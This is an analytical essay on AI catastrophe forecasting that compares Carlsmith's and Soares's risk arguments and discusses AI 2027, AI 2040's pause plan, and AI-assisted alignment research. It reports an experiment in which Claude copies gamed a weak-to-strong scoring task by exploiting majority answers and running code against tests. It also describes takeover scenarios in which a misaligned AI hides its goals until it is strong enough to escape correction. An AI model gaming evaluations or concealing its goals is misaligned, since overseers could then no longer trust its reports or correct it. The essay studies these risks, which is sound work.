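The most likely path in the ten-route example ends in disaster only because the example makes disaster the default. Suppose instead that the world is safe unless one of ten independent dangers destroys it, each with an 8% chance of doing so. The most likely path would then end well, although the chance of disaster would be 57%. So the arithmetic explains a bad ending only if the forecaster already thinks that disaster will happen unless someone prevents it.

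Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, treats disaster as the outcome that needs many things to happen. He divides the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, and estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. People will be able to build, at a practical cost, AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at skills such as science or strategy (65%).
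2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

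"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", by Joseph Carlsmith, multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. A mainline scenario based on his original numbers would end quite well. Taking the likelier answer at each premise gives a world that builds AI systems capable of advanced strategic planning and finds that aligned ones are not much harder to build than misaligned ones. That outcome has a probability of 31%. There are seven possible outcomes, because any of the six premises could be the first to fail or all of them could hold. The most likely, at 35%, is that nobody can build such systems by 2070.

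Soares, writing as So8res (2022), makes the opposite argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He puts the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now living at over 90%. He thinks survival is the narrow outcome, though people had thought he was predicting a specific and unlikely catastrophe. For people to survive, there has to be a way to use early AI to keep the world safe, and a leading organisation has to know about it and have enough time to carry it out. Alignment researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without an advanced AI to study. The organisation also has to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and it mustn't leak the technology.

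An argument is disjunctive when any one of several events is enough for its conclusion, and conjunctive when all of them have to happen. Soares's argument is disjunctive about disaster, so survival requires avoiding every one of the events that would cause it. Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive about disaster. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low".

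Yudkowsky objects that estimates like Carlsmith's commit what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* comes from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's estimates, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

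Arbital suggests several reasons why this method gives probabilities that are too low. People know they should judge each stage as if the earlier ones had already happened, but they don't change their picture of the world enough when they only imagine those earlier stages. A Trump who had won the early primaries was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Some stages also turn out to be optional. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

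Carlsmith knew about this objection and repeated his estimate with only three premises, and again with the premises reworded to say that things would go well. The answers all agreed, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also says 5% is strictly a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for this.

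The same objection applies in reverse to Soares's argument, because anyone can make survival look unlikely by listing more things that have to go right. Soares anticipates this and agrees that his requirements are correlated. He thinks they all depend on humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. That chance can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competent people will be, however many problems he lists.

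Correlation therefore lowers the odds when one success is enough, as in the ten-route example, and raises them when everything has to go right. Suppose survival has three requirements, and each has a 50% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all three is 12.5%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent and has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, and an 80% chance that it isn't and has only a 40% chance. Each requirement still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three rises to about 20%.

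The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* applies the objection to one part of the pessimists' case. Its pessimist supposes that two dozen things change between the time when developers can still correct an AI and the time when it is too powerful to correct. Developers would then need two dozen solutions to work the first time. The other speaker replies that if each solution has a 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only 29%. For that chance to reach 90%, each solution would need a 99.6% chance, a figure almost nobody would dare to give. The same reasoning would once have implied that AI could never draw attractive pictures, because it would have to learn hands, birds, composition and colour separately, but the same training process taught all of them.

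One commenter on the dialogue points out that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the mistake must be in the numbers or in treating optional stages as necessary. The commenter also suggests using a team's track record to judge how far the problems are connected, which is more useful evidence than the length of either list. A team that noticed each earlier problem only after it appeared will probably miss the next one too, whereas a team that anticipated every small problem deserves more trust with a large one.

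Arguments that list many ways for things to go wrong can also produce misleading probabilities. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of Yudkowsky's objection. Suppose someone lists fifteen independent ways for AI to cause a disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 10% chance. The chance that at least one happens is then 79%. If the right figure for each were 3%, the chance would be 37%. Few people can tell 3% from 10% by intuition, especially for something that has never happened.

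Both lists also mix the two structures. Each of Soares's requirements could be met in several ways, and he concedes that some could replace others, since a good enough technical solution might make global cooperation unnecessary. Suppose survival needs three independent things, and each has ten independent routes with an 8% chance of working. Each requirement then has a 57% chance of being met, and the chance of survival is 18%. That is still far better than the most likely path suggests, because all thirty routes fail in that path. Soares is right that a long list of real requirements makes survival unlikely, but his list doesn't by itself support a figure of over 90% for ruin. That figure rests mostly on his low opinion of how competently people will behave.

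### Institutions that don't react

A story can also end badly because the AI in it changes much faster than the people and governments around it. In *AI 2027*, the American government behaves in 2027 much as it did in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that Congress and the courts don't step in because they are too slow, too poorly informed, and either divided or inclined to defer to the president.

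Carlsmith expects more of a reaction. He thinks people could see failures of increasing severity, such as AI systems stealing money or taking control of infrastructure, and respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. A bad enough failure might lead to worldwide bans that would seem impossible in calmer times. He notes that nuclear accidents greatly reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. But he says this might not be enough, because AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from failures, safer systems might be too expensive to compete, and a misaligned AI might behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to.

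Soares thinks the response to COVID-19 shows that people won't react well to a warning. He complains that the American government, among other things, banned private testing and told people not to use protective equipment. But the same government helped pay for vaccines, which were ready within a year. The fastest earlier vaccine had taken about four years. A forecaster in January 2020 who assumed that institutions would behave as usual would have been roughly right about testing and badly wrong about vaccines.

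As with the ten routes, a forecaster can expect a reaction without being able to say which one, so the most likely path may contain no drastic policy. Leaving out political surprises makes a scenario too calm, which is part of Harms's complaint about smoothness. But it may not make the ending too gloomy, because some drastic policies might make things worse. For example, a government might take over its country's AI companies in order to race faster.

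Holding institutions fixed is also more reasonable in a fast story than in a slow one. *AI 2027* gives Congress less than a year between the first superhuman programmer and superintelligence. If the same events took fifteen years, American voters would have elected seven new Congresses, and it would be surprising if none of them acted.

### Writing to warn

Some people choose a bad ending because they want to prevent it. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) starts from a bad 2030 and works backwards to the scenarios that might have caused it. It considers several because an intervention against one danger can make another worse. Restricting access to the most powerful models, for example, might stop criminals from using them but leave too much power with a few companies or a government. This is a sensible way to compare policies, but it isn't evidence that 2030 will be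 bad, because the exercise starts from that assumption.

*AI 2027* says its team didn't choose the "race" ending in advance but did set out to give the "slowdown" version a hopeful one, which took several attempts. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the difficulty to having to reach a good outcome "from a rather difficult situation".

If that account is accurate, it is some evidence that the bad ending came from the team's beliefs about AI, not from a wish to frighten people. But a story is harder to write if it has to reach any chosen ending. The team could have tested this by writing a third version with a different ending fixed in advance, such as a nuclear war in 2029. If that version had been as hard to write as the hopeful one, the difficulty of the hopeful one would be little evidence that good outcomes are unlikely.

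The story also splits late, at the committee's vote. By then, OpenBrain has a misaligned AI that does most of its research, and China has stolen an earlier model. A hopeful branch that started in 2025 would have left two more years for a safety invention or a treaty. The team's difficulty is therefore better evidence about the chances of recovering from a crisis than about the chances of avoiding one.

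A collection of scenarios can also mislead even if every writer is honest, because people who expect disaster may be more likely to write one. Suppose 30 out of 100 potential writers expect AI to end in disaster, and these 30 are five times as likely as the others to spend months on a scenario. About 68% of the finished scenarios would then end in disaster. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about his own report. He says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it, as is anyone who chooses to write such a report. He tried to correct for this but found it difficult.

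### How other scenarios end

Several other detailed scenarios don't end in extinction, though most of those aren't cheerful. This suggests that writing a single path isn't enough to produce that ending.

In *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, which the blogger L Rudolf L published in early 2025, researchers learn by 2027 how to train a model so that it will accept having its goals changed. American politicians argue over laws to keep humans in jobs, and in 2033 Congress passes an act that lets ordinary people borrow money to buy robots and hire them out. By 2040 the world's factories produce over a thousand times as much as in 2025. Americans no longer have to die of old age, and the whole world will probably be materially comfortable within a few years. But AIs make nearly all the important decisions. Governments no longer need their people for work or defence, and North Korea has let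 much of its population starve. The AIs do what individual humans ask, but competition between countries and companies leaves most people without any influence.

This ending is bad in spite of the safety invention, because the remaining problem is political and better alignment wouldn't fix it. Readers who discussed the scenario noticed that the alignment problem is solved with little explanation, which shows how easily a writer can insert a required invention when the story doesn't need a disaster.

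Chapin Lenthall-Cleary, Cole Gaboriault and Alicia Lopez wrote *A Medium Scenario* in June 2025 in answer to the *AI 2027* team's call for alternatives. In their scenario, nobody solves alignment, but AI never becomes much cleverer than a bright human because higher intelligence takes too much computing power. It can still do most jobs. By 2035 Americans live fairly comfortably on a government income and spend their days with AI-generated videos and artificial friends, and women have on average about 0.1 children. Humanity survives but never reaches the stars. The writers say they wanted to give a concrete example of a plausible future, not an exact prediction, so that people could see which threats to prepare for. The scenario is therefore partly a warning.

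Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story* has one branch in which humans lose control of AI and another in which China keeps control. Extinction is only one of several endings in these stories, but in all of them ordinary people end up with much less say over their future, which a reader could reasonably count as ending badly. This similarity might be a sign that the outcome is likely by many routes, or it might only mean that people who write about AI in this much detail have similar worries.

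The most prominent forecast with a calmer outlook is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They expect many people's jobs to consist increasingly of supervising and controlling AI. They reject the idea that a superintelligence will suddenly escape human control, and they don't present their forecast as a story with dated events.

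That is probably because a forecast in which most things change slowly gives a writer little to narrate, since its main claim is that certain dramatic events won't happen. CFG also left one uneventful future out of its set because it was less useful to policymakers. Anyone who counts the endings of detailed stories will therefore undercount the people who expect things to go fairly well, including some who have thought about it carefully.

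### If the outlook really is bad

The simplest explanation for a bad ending is that the forecaster thinks a bad ending is likely. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in 2024, ten months before *AI 2027* came out, that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. We don't need the ten-route arithmetic to explain why someone with this view writes a story that ends in disaster, because a path chosen at random from the futures he considers possible would probably end that way too.

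Other AI experts disagree with him. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, though 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least 10%. A researcher at the median would have no reason to end their most likely scenario with everyone dead, but could still write one that went badly in less extreme ways.

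But a forecaster who thinks disaster is 43% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely might write the same story. In the ten-route example, lowering each route's chance from 8% to 1% raises the chance of disaster from 43% to 90%, but the failure of all ten is the most likely path either way. Readers who want to know how likely the writer thinks disaster is therefore need to ask for a probability as well. Even a sincere probability may be too high if, as Deutsch argues, people can see present problems but not the solutions that will come later.

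### The planning fallacy points the other way

Psychologists have found that imagining a future in detail usually makes people too optimistic, which seems to conflict with these pessimistic forecasts. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the best-known experiments in 1994. In one, 37 psychology students finishing their theses predicted when they would hand them in. On average, they expected to take 34 days, or 27 if everything went as well as it possibly could and 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55 days on average, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date.

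In another experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. They mostly described how they would do the work and rarely mentioned similar tasks that had gone wrong. As a remedy, the researchers then asked some students to recall when they had finished earlier assignments and to use this to describe how the new one was likely to go. About 60% of these students finished by the time they had predicted, compared with about 30% of those who made an ordinary prediction. Recalling the past without connecting it to the new task helped much less.

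In 2000, Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues tested whether imagining a bad outcome would also improve people's predictions. In three experiments, they asked people to describe how a task might go badly, and sometimes also how it might go better. People found the bad versions less plausible, and their predictions hardly changed. So writing a pessimistic scenario doesn't necessarily make a person's forecast more pessimistic.

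Both groups of researchers also asked people to predict when somebody else would finish. Observers in the 1994 study expected others to take longer than they actually did, and paid more attention to past delays than people predicting their own finish times. In the last of Newby-Clark's experiments, people took pessimistic scenarios into account when the task was someone else's. The researchers concluded that people ignore bad scenarios about their own work partly because they want to finish on time.

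People who write AI scenarios are mostly observers. They aren't building superintelligence, and many of them hope that nobody else will soon. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect them to be too optimistic about whether the world will be all right, and they might even share the pessimism of the observers in the experiments. But the experiments measured how long ordinary tasks took, which is very different from whether a civilisation survives. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on the future of the world, and it would be hard to get enough outcomes to compare with the predictions.

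The results probably apply better to the timetable. An AI company's attempt to build superintelligence is a project with a plan, like a student's thesis, so Harms's charge that *AI 2027* commits the planning fallacy is plausible. In *AI 2027*, the first superhuman programmer arrives 23 months after publication. If AI companies overran by the same proportion as the students, it would arrive after about 38 months, in the middle of 2028. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, but even a smaller delay would give safety researchers a good deal of extra time.

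So an optimistic mistake about one project can make the whole story too pessimistic. A student's plan ends happily when the thesis is finished on time. *AI 2027* describes two projects, one to make AI more capable and one to make it safe, and disaster follows because the capability project finishes first. A writer who imagined both going smoothly might get a happy ending. A writer who imagines the capability project in detail, but thinks about the safety project mainly as a list of things that could go wrong, is treating capability work as the students treated their own theses and safety work as observers treated other people's work.

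## Which way unknown inventions would push AI outcomes

A forecaster who has left inventions out of a story still has to decide which way to correct it. One new training method might make AI systems trustworthy, while another might make dangerous systems so cheap to build that no government could control them. Yudkowsky thinks surprises seldom help, though people tend to hope they will when a story ends in disaster.

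### The rocket argument

In the conversations that MIRI published in late 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that he might be wrong about how AI works, but he took little comfort from this. If engineers have misunderstood something fundamental about rocketry, he argued, their first rocket is much more likely to explode than to go exactly where they wanted on half the expected fuel.

The reasoning is that very few possible rocket designs work, and engineers rely on a theory to find one that does. If the theory is wrong, they are more or less guessing, and most guesses fail. A plan for safe AI that depends on a theory of how AI systems learn has the same weakness.

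This is a good argument about plans, but it works less well for forecasts. The engineers expect their rocket to fly, so if they are wrong, the outcome could be much worse than they expect. Yudkowsky expects the rocket to explode, so if he is wrong, the outcome could hardly be worse than he expects. Suppose a forecaster thinks disaster is 95% likely if their model of AI is right and 50% likely if it is wrong, and that there is a 20% chance it is wrong. The overall chance of disaster is then 86%. Model error could push the estimate above 95% only if disaster were more than 95% likely when the model is wrong.

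Yudkowsky could answer that even someone who knows nothing about rockets should expect an untested one to explode, so the outlook is nearly as bad if his model is wrong. That is reasonable for rockets, but for AI it depends on whether survival or disaster requires many things to happen, and Carlsmith and Soares disagree about that. The rocket argument will therefore mostly persuade people who already think survival requires many things to go right.

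On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced, only partly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are p/(1 − p), so every doubling of the odds adds the same amount of dignity. Doubling the odds raises a 1% chance of survival to 2%, and a 40% chance to 57%. An invention that doubled the odds would hardly change the outlook for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but seven such doublings would raise a 1% chance to 56%.

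In the same post, he said that positive model violations do happen, but he thought any particular one that somebody hopes for is much less likely. He was warning people who decide that everyone will die unless some convenient thing is true, and then plan as if it were true. If a different piece of good luck arrives, they won't be able to use it.

This advice is sound even for people much more hopeful than Yudkowsky. If ten possible inventions each have an 8% chance of working, it is reasonable to expect at least one to work but foolish to rely on any particular one. A plan that needs two particular inventions to work has a 0.6% chance of success.

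### Success without a surprise

Karnofsky replied in 2023 with what he called "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, even if the groups working on AI risk never grew or gained influence and nobody had a very surprising insight. On his account, avoiding a takeover would therefore take some luck, but no positive model violation.

It has two stages. In the first, companies train AI systems about as capable as people, and these turn out to be fairly safe. This might happen because a model trained on a lot of human writing already has the concept of doing what a supervisor wants, and modest further training is enough to make it act on that concept. Companies could also use measures that people could already describe in 2023, such as rewarding one AI for finding evidence that another is dangerous.

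In the second stage, the safe systems greatly outnumber the unsafe ones and help contain them. The safe systems might find a cheap alignment method that works for smarter systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments act. They might also repair security holes so well that even a very capable AI couldn't escape the computers it runs on.

Karnofsky expects society to handle all this badly, but he thinks most successful human projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, look like "dumpster fires" from up close. A bed net with large holes can still stop someone from catching malaria, whereas a rocket with a hole in it, Yudkowsky's comparison, is generally lost. Much of their disagreement is about whether flawed safety measures for AI can still work, like the net, or generally fail, like the rocket.

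Karnofsky names three main objections to his account. AI might too quickly become far more capable than its supervisors, human-level ability might bring dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if heavily outnumbered. He thinks each objection is less than 50% likely to be right. Even so, if each had an independent 49% chance of being right and any one were enough to defeat his account, there would be only a 13% chance that all three were wrong.

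One part of his case has also weakened. He found it encouraging that the best models of the time had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, though he guessed this would get worse. Companies have since used much more reinforcement learning that rewards results.

Christiano had published his own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky in June 2022. He agreed that AI might well take over, but he thought Yudkowsky often confused the claim that the first critical attempt at alignment has to succeed with the claim that nobody can learn anything from earlier attempts. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets and reached orbit with the fourth, in 2008. Engineers whose theory is wrong can still build a working rocket if they survive the failures and learn from them.

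Kokotajlo has given a good reason to doubt that alignment allows this. In an interview published in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that a smart enough AI might realise that its goals are not the intended ones and hide this until it no longer needs to. Its developers would then lack the clear sign of failure that engineers get when a rocket explodes.

### Inventions that would make the outlook worse

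Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for ideas about AI safety, argued in 2025 that the most important missing invention is a dangerous one. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning method closer to the human brain's, which nobody has worked out yet, and not from language models. Such a method must exist, because the brain uses one. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI will need much less computing power than today's models. He also thinks a small team could go from a system that impresses nobody to superintelligence with very little further research.

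He also expects this kind of AI to be harder to align. Language models learn mainly by imitating human writing, so they pick up many human habits, including considerate ones. A brain-like system would learn mainly by pursuing rewards, and nobody knows how to design a reward that would make it care about people. It also wouldn't reason in English, so people could no longer check it by reading its reasoning, which is one of the best current ways of checking a model.

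If Byrnes is right, a forecast based on language models would be too optimistic about alignment and could be badly wrong about the date in either direction. Language models have kept improving quickly since he wrote, which makes his doubts about them less plausible. But the danger doesn't depend on those doubts, because language models that are good at research might find the new method.

The same line of research might also help. People have brains of this kind, and most people care about others. Byrnes spends much of his time trying to work out which parts of the brain produce this concern, hoping engineers could copy them. Whether an unknown invention turns out good or bad may therefore depend on whether somebody finds those parts before the rest of the design.

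Other inventions would make regulation harder. Governments can watch AI companies fairly easily because the most capable systems need enormous data centres. The deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040: Plan A* relies heavily on this, as Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. If better methods eventually made it possible to train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers, neither country could be sure the other was keeping the deal.

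A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently from the team behind the plan, estimates that a secret project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every 8 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a 30-fold disadvantage would disappear in a little over three years. Their range of 5 to 14 months gives two to six years.

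The team thinks a secret project would need more than a decade to become decisive, partly because it would have to go beyond what the companies could do before the deal. The estimate also depends on the deal slowing the invention of better methods, which the plan tries to do. Gundlach's finding that much of the past improvement shows up only in very large models gives the estimate some support, since a small secret project would benefit less from that improvement. But an invention like the one Byrnes describes could remove this disadvantage at once. He estimates that once the new method is known, tens of thousands of people or groups worldwide could use it to build superintelligence.

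The plan also requires companies to publish nearly all their research so outsiders can check whether it is safe. One LessWrong commenter objected that researchers who share everything might find and publish this kind of method, and wanted governments to punish people for spreading new results. The commenter pointed out that Google published the transformer freely, and that OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

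### Inventions that would improve it

A reliable alignment method is the most obvious helpful invention. Alexander describes a best case in which researchers replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it will let people correct it. Nobody knows whether such an AI is possible. If it is, inventing it would be as large a change as the one Byrnes expects, but in the other direction.

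The inventions needed to check compliance with a treaty are much less mysterious. Each country would need devices that show what the other's data centres are doing. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups working on such devices, says they would take one or two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost of less than $10 billion, after which the devices would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These estimates come from people who support the plan, but engineers can list what is missing, as chip makers could for many of the red targets in their roadmap. It is much harder to predict whether either government would agree to install the devices.

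In his July 2025 response to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that in the story the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He argued that a world that could cure most diseases would presumably also have better air filters, quick tests for new airborne germs, and ultraviolet lights that kill them, which would make the biological attack in the "race" ending much harder to carry out. He made similar arguments about hacking, where AI could help people find and fix faults in their software, and about manipulation, where people could have their own AI to warn them.

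His complaint is fair, and an instance of Deutsch's warning about forecasts that include new dangers but no new remedies. But defences have to cover nearly every line of attack to make much difference. Suppose a hostile AI has four independent ways to defeat humanity, each with an 80% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 99.8%, and completely blocking one of the four lowers this only to 99.2%.

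It also matters who builds the defences. By 2030 in the "race" ending, people have let the misaligned AI run much of the economy, so it could easily weaken any air filters that its own factories made. Buterin's remedy works best if people keep some technology that the leading AI doesn't control, including AI systems on their own computers, which they would have to start doing well before the crisis.

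Buterin says he can't tell whether AI will remain a normal technology or superintelligence will arrive around 2030, and he supports defensive technology because it is worth having either way. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, quotes Buterin's comment in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Mowshowitz agrees that defensive technology is useful but doesn't think it would be enough against a superintelligence.

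### Putting both kinds into the arithmetic

In the earlier example with ten routes to safe AI, the chance that at least one would work was 57%. Suppose there are also five independent harmful inventions, each with a 10% chance of arriving, and any one of them is fatal even if researchers have found a safe method. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.9^5, or 59%. The chance of a good outcome falls to 0.57 × 0.59, or about a third.

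The most likely single path, with a probability of 26%, is still the one in which none of the fifteen inventions arrives. A story that follows that path still ends in disaster and is too gloomy.

But this is because the example assumes that disaster is certain without a safety invention. Suppose instead that there is some chance g of a good outcome even if nobody invents anything. With all fifteen possible inventions included, the chance of a good outcome is about

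0.33 + 0.26g.

Given the same list of possible inventions, a forecaster who began with a 10% chance of a good outcome should move up to 36%, and one who began at 90% should move down to 56%. At about 45%, the helpful and harmful inventions cancel out. Both forecasters may have left these inventions out, but the right correction for each depends on the starting forecast as well as on whether inventions usually help.

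The assumption that every harmful invention is fatal is also rather strict. Deutsch thinks knowledge often protects people from dangers they haven't met yet. If a good alignment method made half the harmful inventions harmless, the chance of a good outcome would rise from 33% to about 44%.

A more serious problem is that the two kinds of invention may arrive together. Suppose that in half of possible worlds research goes quickly, and each safety invention has a 16% chance and each harmful one a 20% chance. In the other half, nobody makes any of them. Each invention has the same overall chance as before, but the chance of a good outcome is now 14%, because research that produces a safety invention usually produces something fatal too. If the harmful inventions could arrive only in the worlds without safety inventions, the chance of a good outcome would be 41%. The outcome therefore depends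 heavily on whether people can speed up safety research without also speeding up research that leads to harmful inventions.

### Getting AI to make the missing inventions

Many people who expect alignment to be too hard for human researchers hope that AI will do the work. In his 2022 list, Christiano said he expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research well before they could overpower humanity. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check what such systems produced, arguing that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one.

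Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested a version of this idea in 2026. Its researchers chose a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to teach a stronger one. This is a substitute for the harder problem of people supervising an AI that is smarter than they are. The researchers measured success by how much of the gap between the two models a method closed:

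(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model).

A score of 0 means the strong model did only as well as its teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it at the same time. Each could propose ideas, run experiments and share results with the others. They reached 0.97 after five days and about 800 hours of combined work, which cost around $18,000.

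The methods worked less consistently elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on new maths problems but 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. The copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to use that answer instead of learning from its teacher. Another ran pieces of code against the tests to see which answers were right. The researchers caught and excluded these cases.

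The result is impressive, but Anthropic chose a problem where a single number shows how well a method works, and most alignment problems have no such number. The systems also cheated, which is rather worrying in research about how to supervise systems like them. People could catch the cheating because they knew what a legitimate solution looked like. If a future system proposed a way to align a superintelligence, people might be unable to test it without building one. Christiano is probably right that checking is usually easier than inventing, but his argument depends on this being true for aligning a superintelligence, which is one of the least favourable cases.

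In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares predicts that people working with AI on alignment will probably agree on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer may be that modern methods can't safely produce superintelligence at all, and that people wouldn't want to hear it. Such a discovery would be terrible news for anyone hoping to build superintelligence soon, but it could be the most helpful discovery of all if governments believed it and stopped development in time. Finding out that alignment is harder than expected can therefore improve the chance of survival.

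Richard Ngo, a researcher who debated Yudkowsky in several of the 2021 conversations, has suggested another reason why a huge number of AI researchers might achieve less than expected. He points out that many clever, hard-working people have studied psychology for decades, but their work hasn't added up to a robust understanding of the mind, and much of it failed when others tried to repeat it. Perhaps a billion AI researchers would also produce a lot of work without much understanding. Ngo offers this only as a hypothesis, and AI systems that share results instantly might cooperate much better than people do.

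The same systems can also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. The nine copies of Claude were good at raising a score on an alignment problem, and capability research has many scores to raise too. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at the present speed, while superintelligence is five years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment will take one year, but superintelligence will arrive in six months, when the alignment work is only half done. To finish in time, alignment research would have to speed up more than twice as much as capability research.

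Some of the work may be impossible to speed up, such as waiting to see how a system behaves after a year of use. If just one of the ten years of work is like this, even infinitely fast AI researchers couldn't finish within six months, and only delaying superintelligence would help.

### How much time to buy

*AI 2040*, a scenario Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is built around such a delay. The team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal between the United States and China. Under the deal, the two countries raise the permitted level of AI together, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI is about as good as the best human experts. Companies keep these systems in guarded data centres, where billions of them work on alignment while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them.

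In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo says that ten years probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. He thinks a few years could be enough with a billion AI researchers, provided they are aligned, match human researchers in ability and think a hundred times as fast. Alignment is a demanding condition, because people would have to solve part of the problem before getting this help. The plan relies at first on confining the systems, so that people can get useful work out of AIs they don't yet trust.

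The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok objected that time alone doesn't produce safety inventions. He asked what researchers could have learned about making Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, safe if everyone had paused in 2023. Larsen answered that the pause in the plan wouldn't start until AI reaches the level of top human experts. This seems like a good answer, because researchers would then have something close to the dangerous systems to study, and a lot of help from AI. It also means when a pause starts can matter as much as how long it lasts.

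A longer pause also has risks. Alexander worries most that the deal will collapse, and he notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project also gets more time to catch up, and dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases continue in the meantime. Kokotajlo adds that the world would go on making chips during the pause, so if the deal broke down, the new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If that happens, he wants countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal.

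The countries would also have to decide what to do about new training methods that appear during the pause. In the story, they ban those that most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this only helps powerful countries see what to use force against. A member of the team replied to the post that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one. For now, the plan's protection against a harmful invention depends on governments recognising and agreeing that it is harmful.

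The team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does, so the chance that it happens and avoids total catastrophe is about 4% to 17%. He doesn't expect the world to solve alignment in time.

Ngo worked on the plan as a paid consultant, and the team asked him to publish his remaining criticisms. He had advised them to remove every date after the deal begins. How fast the world should move after that depends on things nobody can predict, such as how quickly alignment research advances and what voters want. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. Ngo finds this far too abrupt. He also worries that many people will remember only that the team recommends handing power to AI by 2040.

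The team accepts part of this. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, they say the plan will obviously never happen exactly as written. They wish they had separated their predictions from their recommendations more clearly, but think this is inherently difficult in this kind of scenario. According to Mowshowitz, they would also prefer a slower handover, and Larsen has pointed readers to a supplement that distinguishes the realistic parts from the hopeful ones. Mowshowitz defends the dates because he thinks critics would have ridiculed a scenario without any.

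The plan is more flexible than its title suggests, since it allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander says that superintelligence arrives so soon after the 2040 handover only for "narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs they trust say it will take that long. But relying on the AIs' advice about when it is safe helps only if people have already solved enough of the alignment problem to trust that advice.

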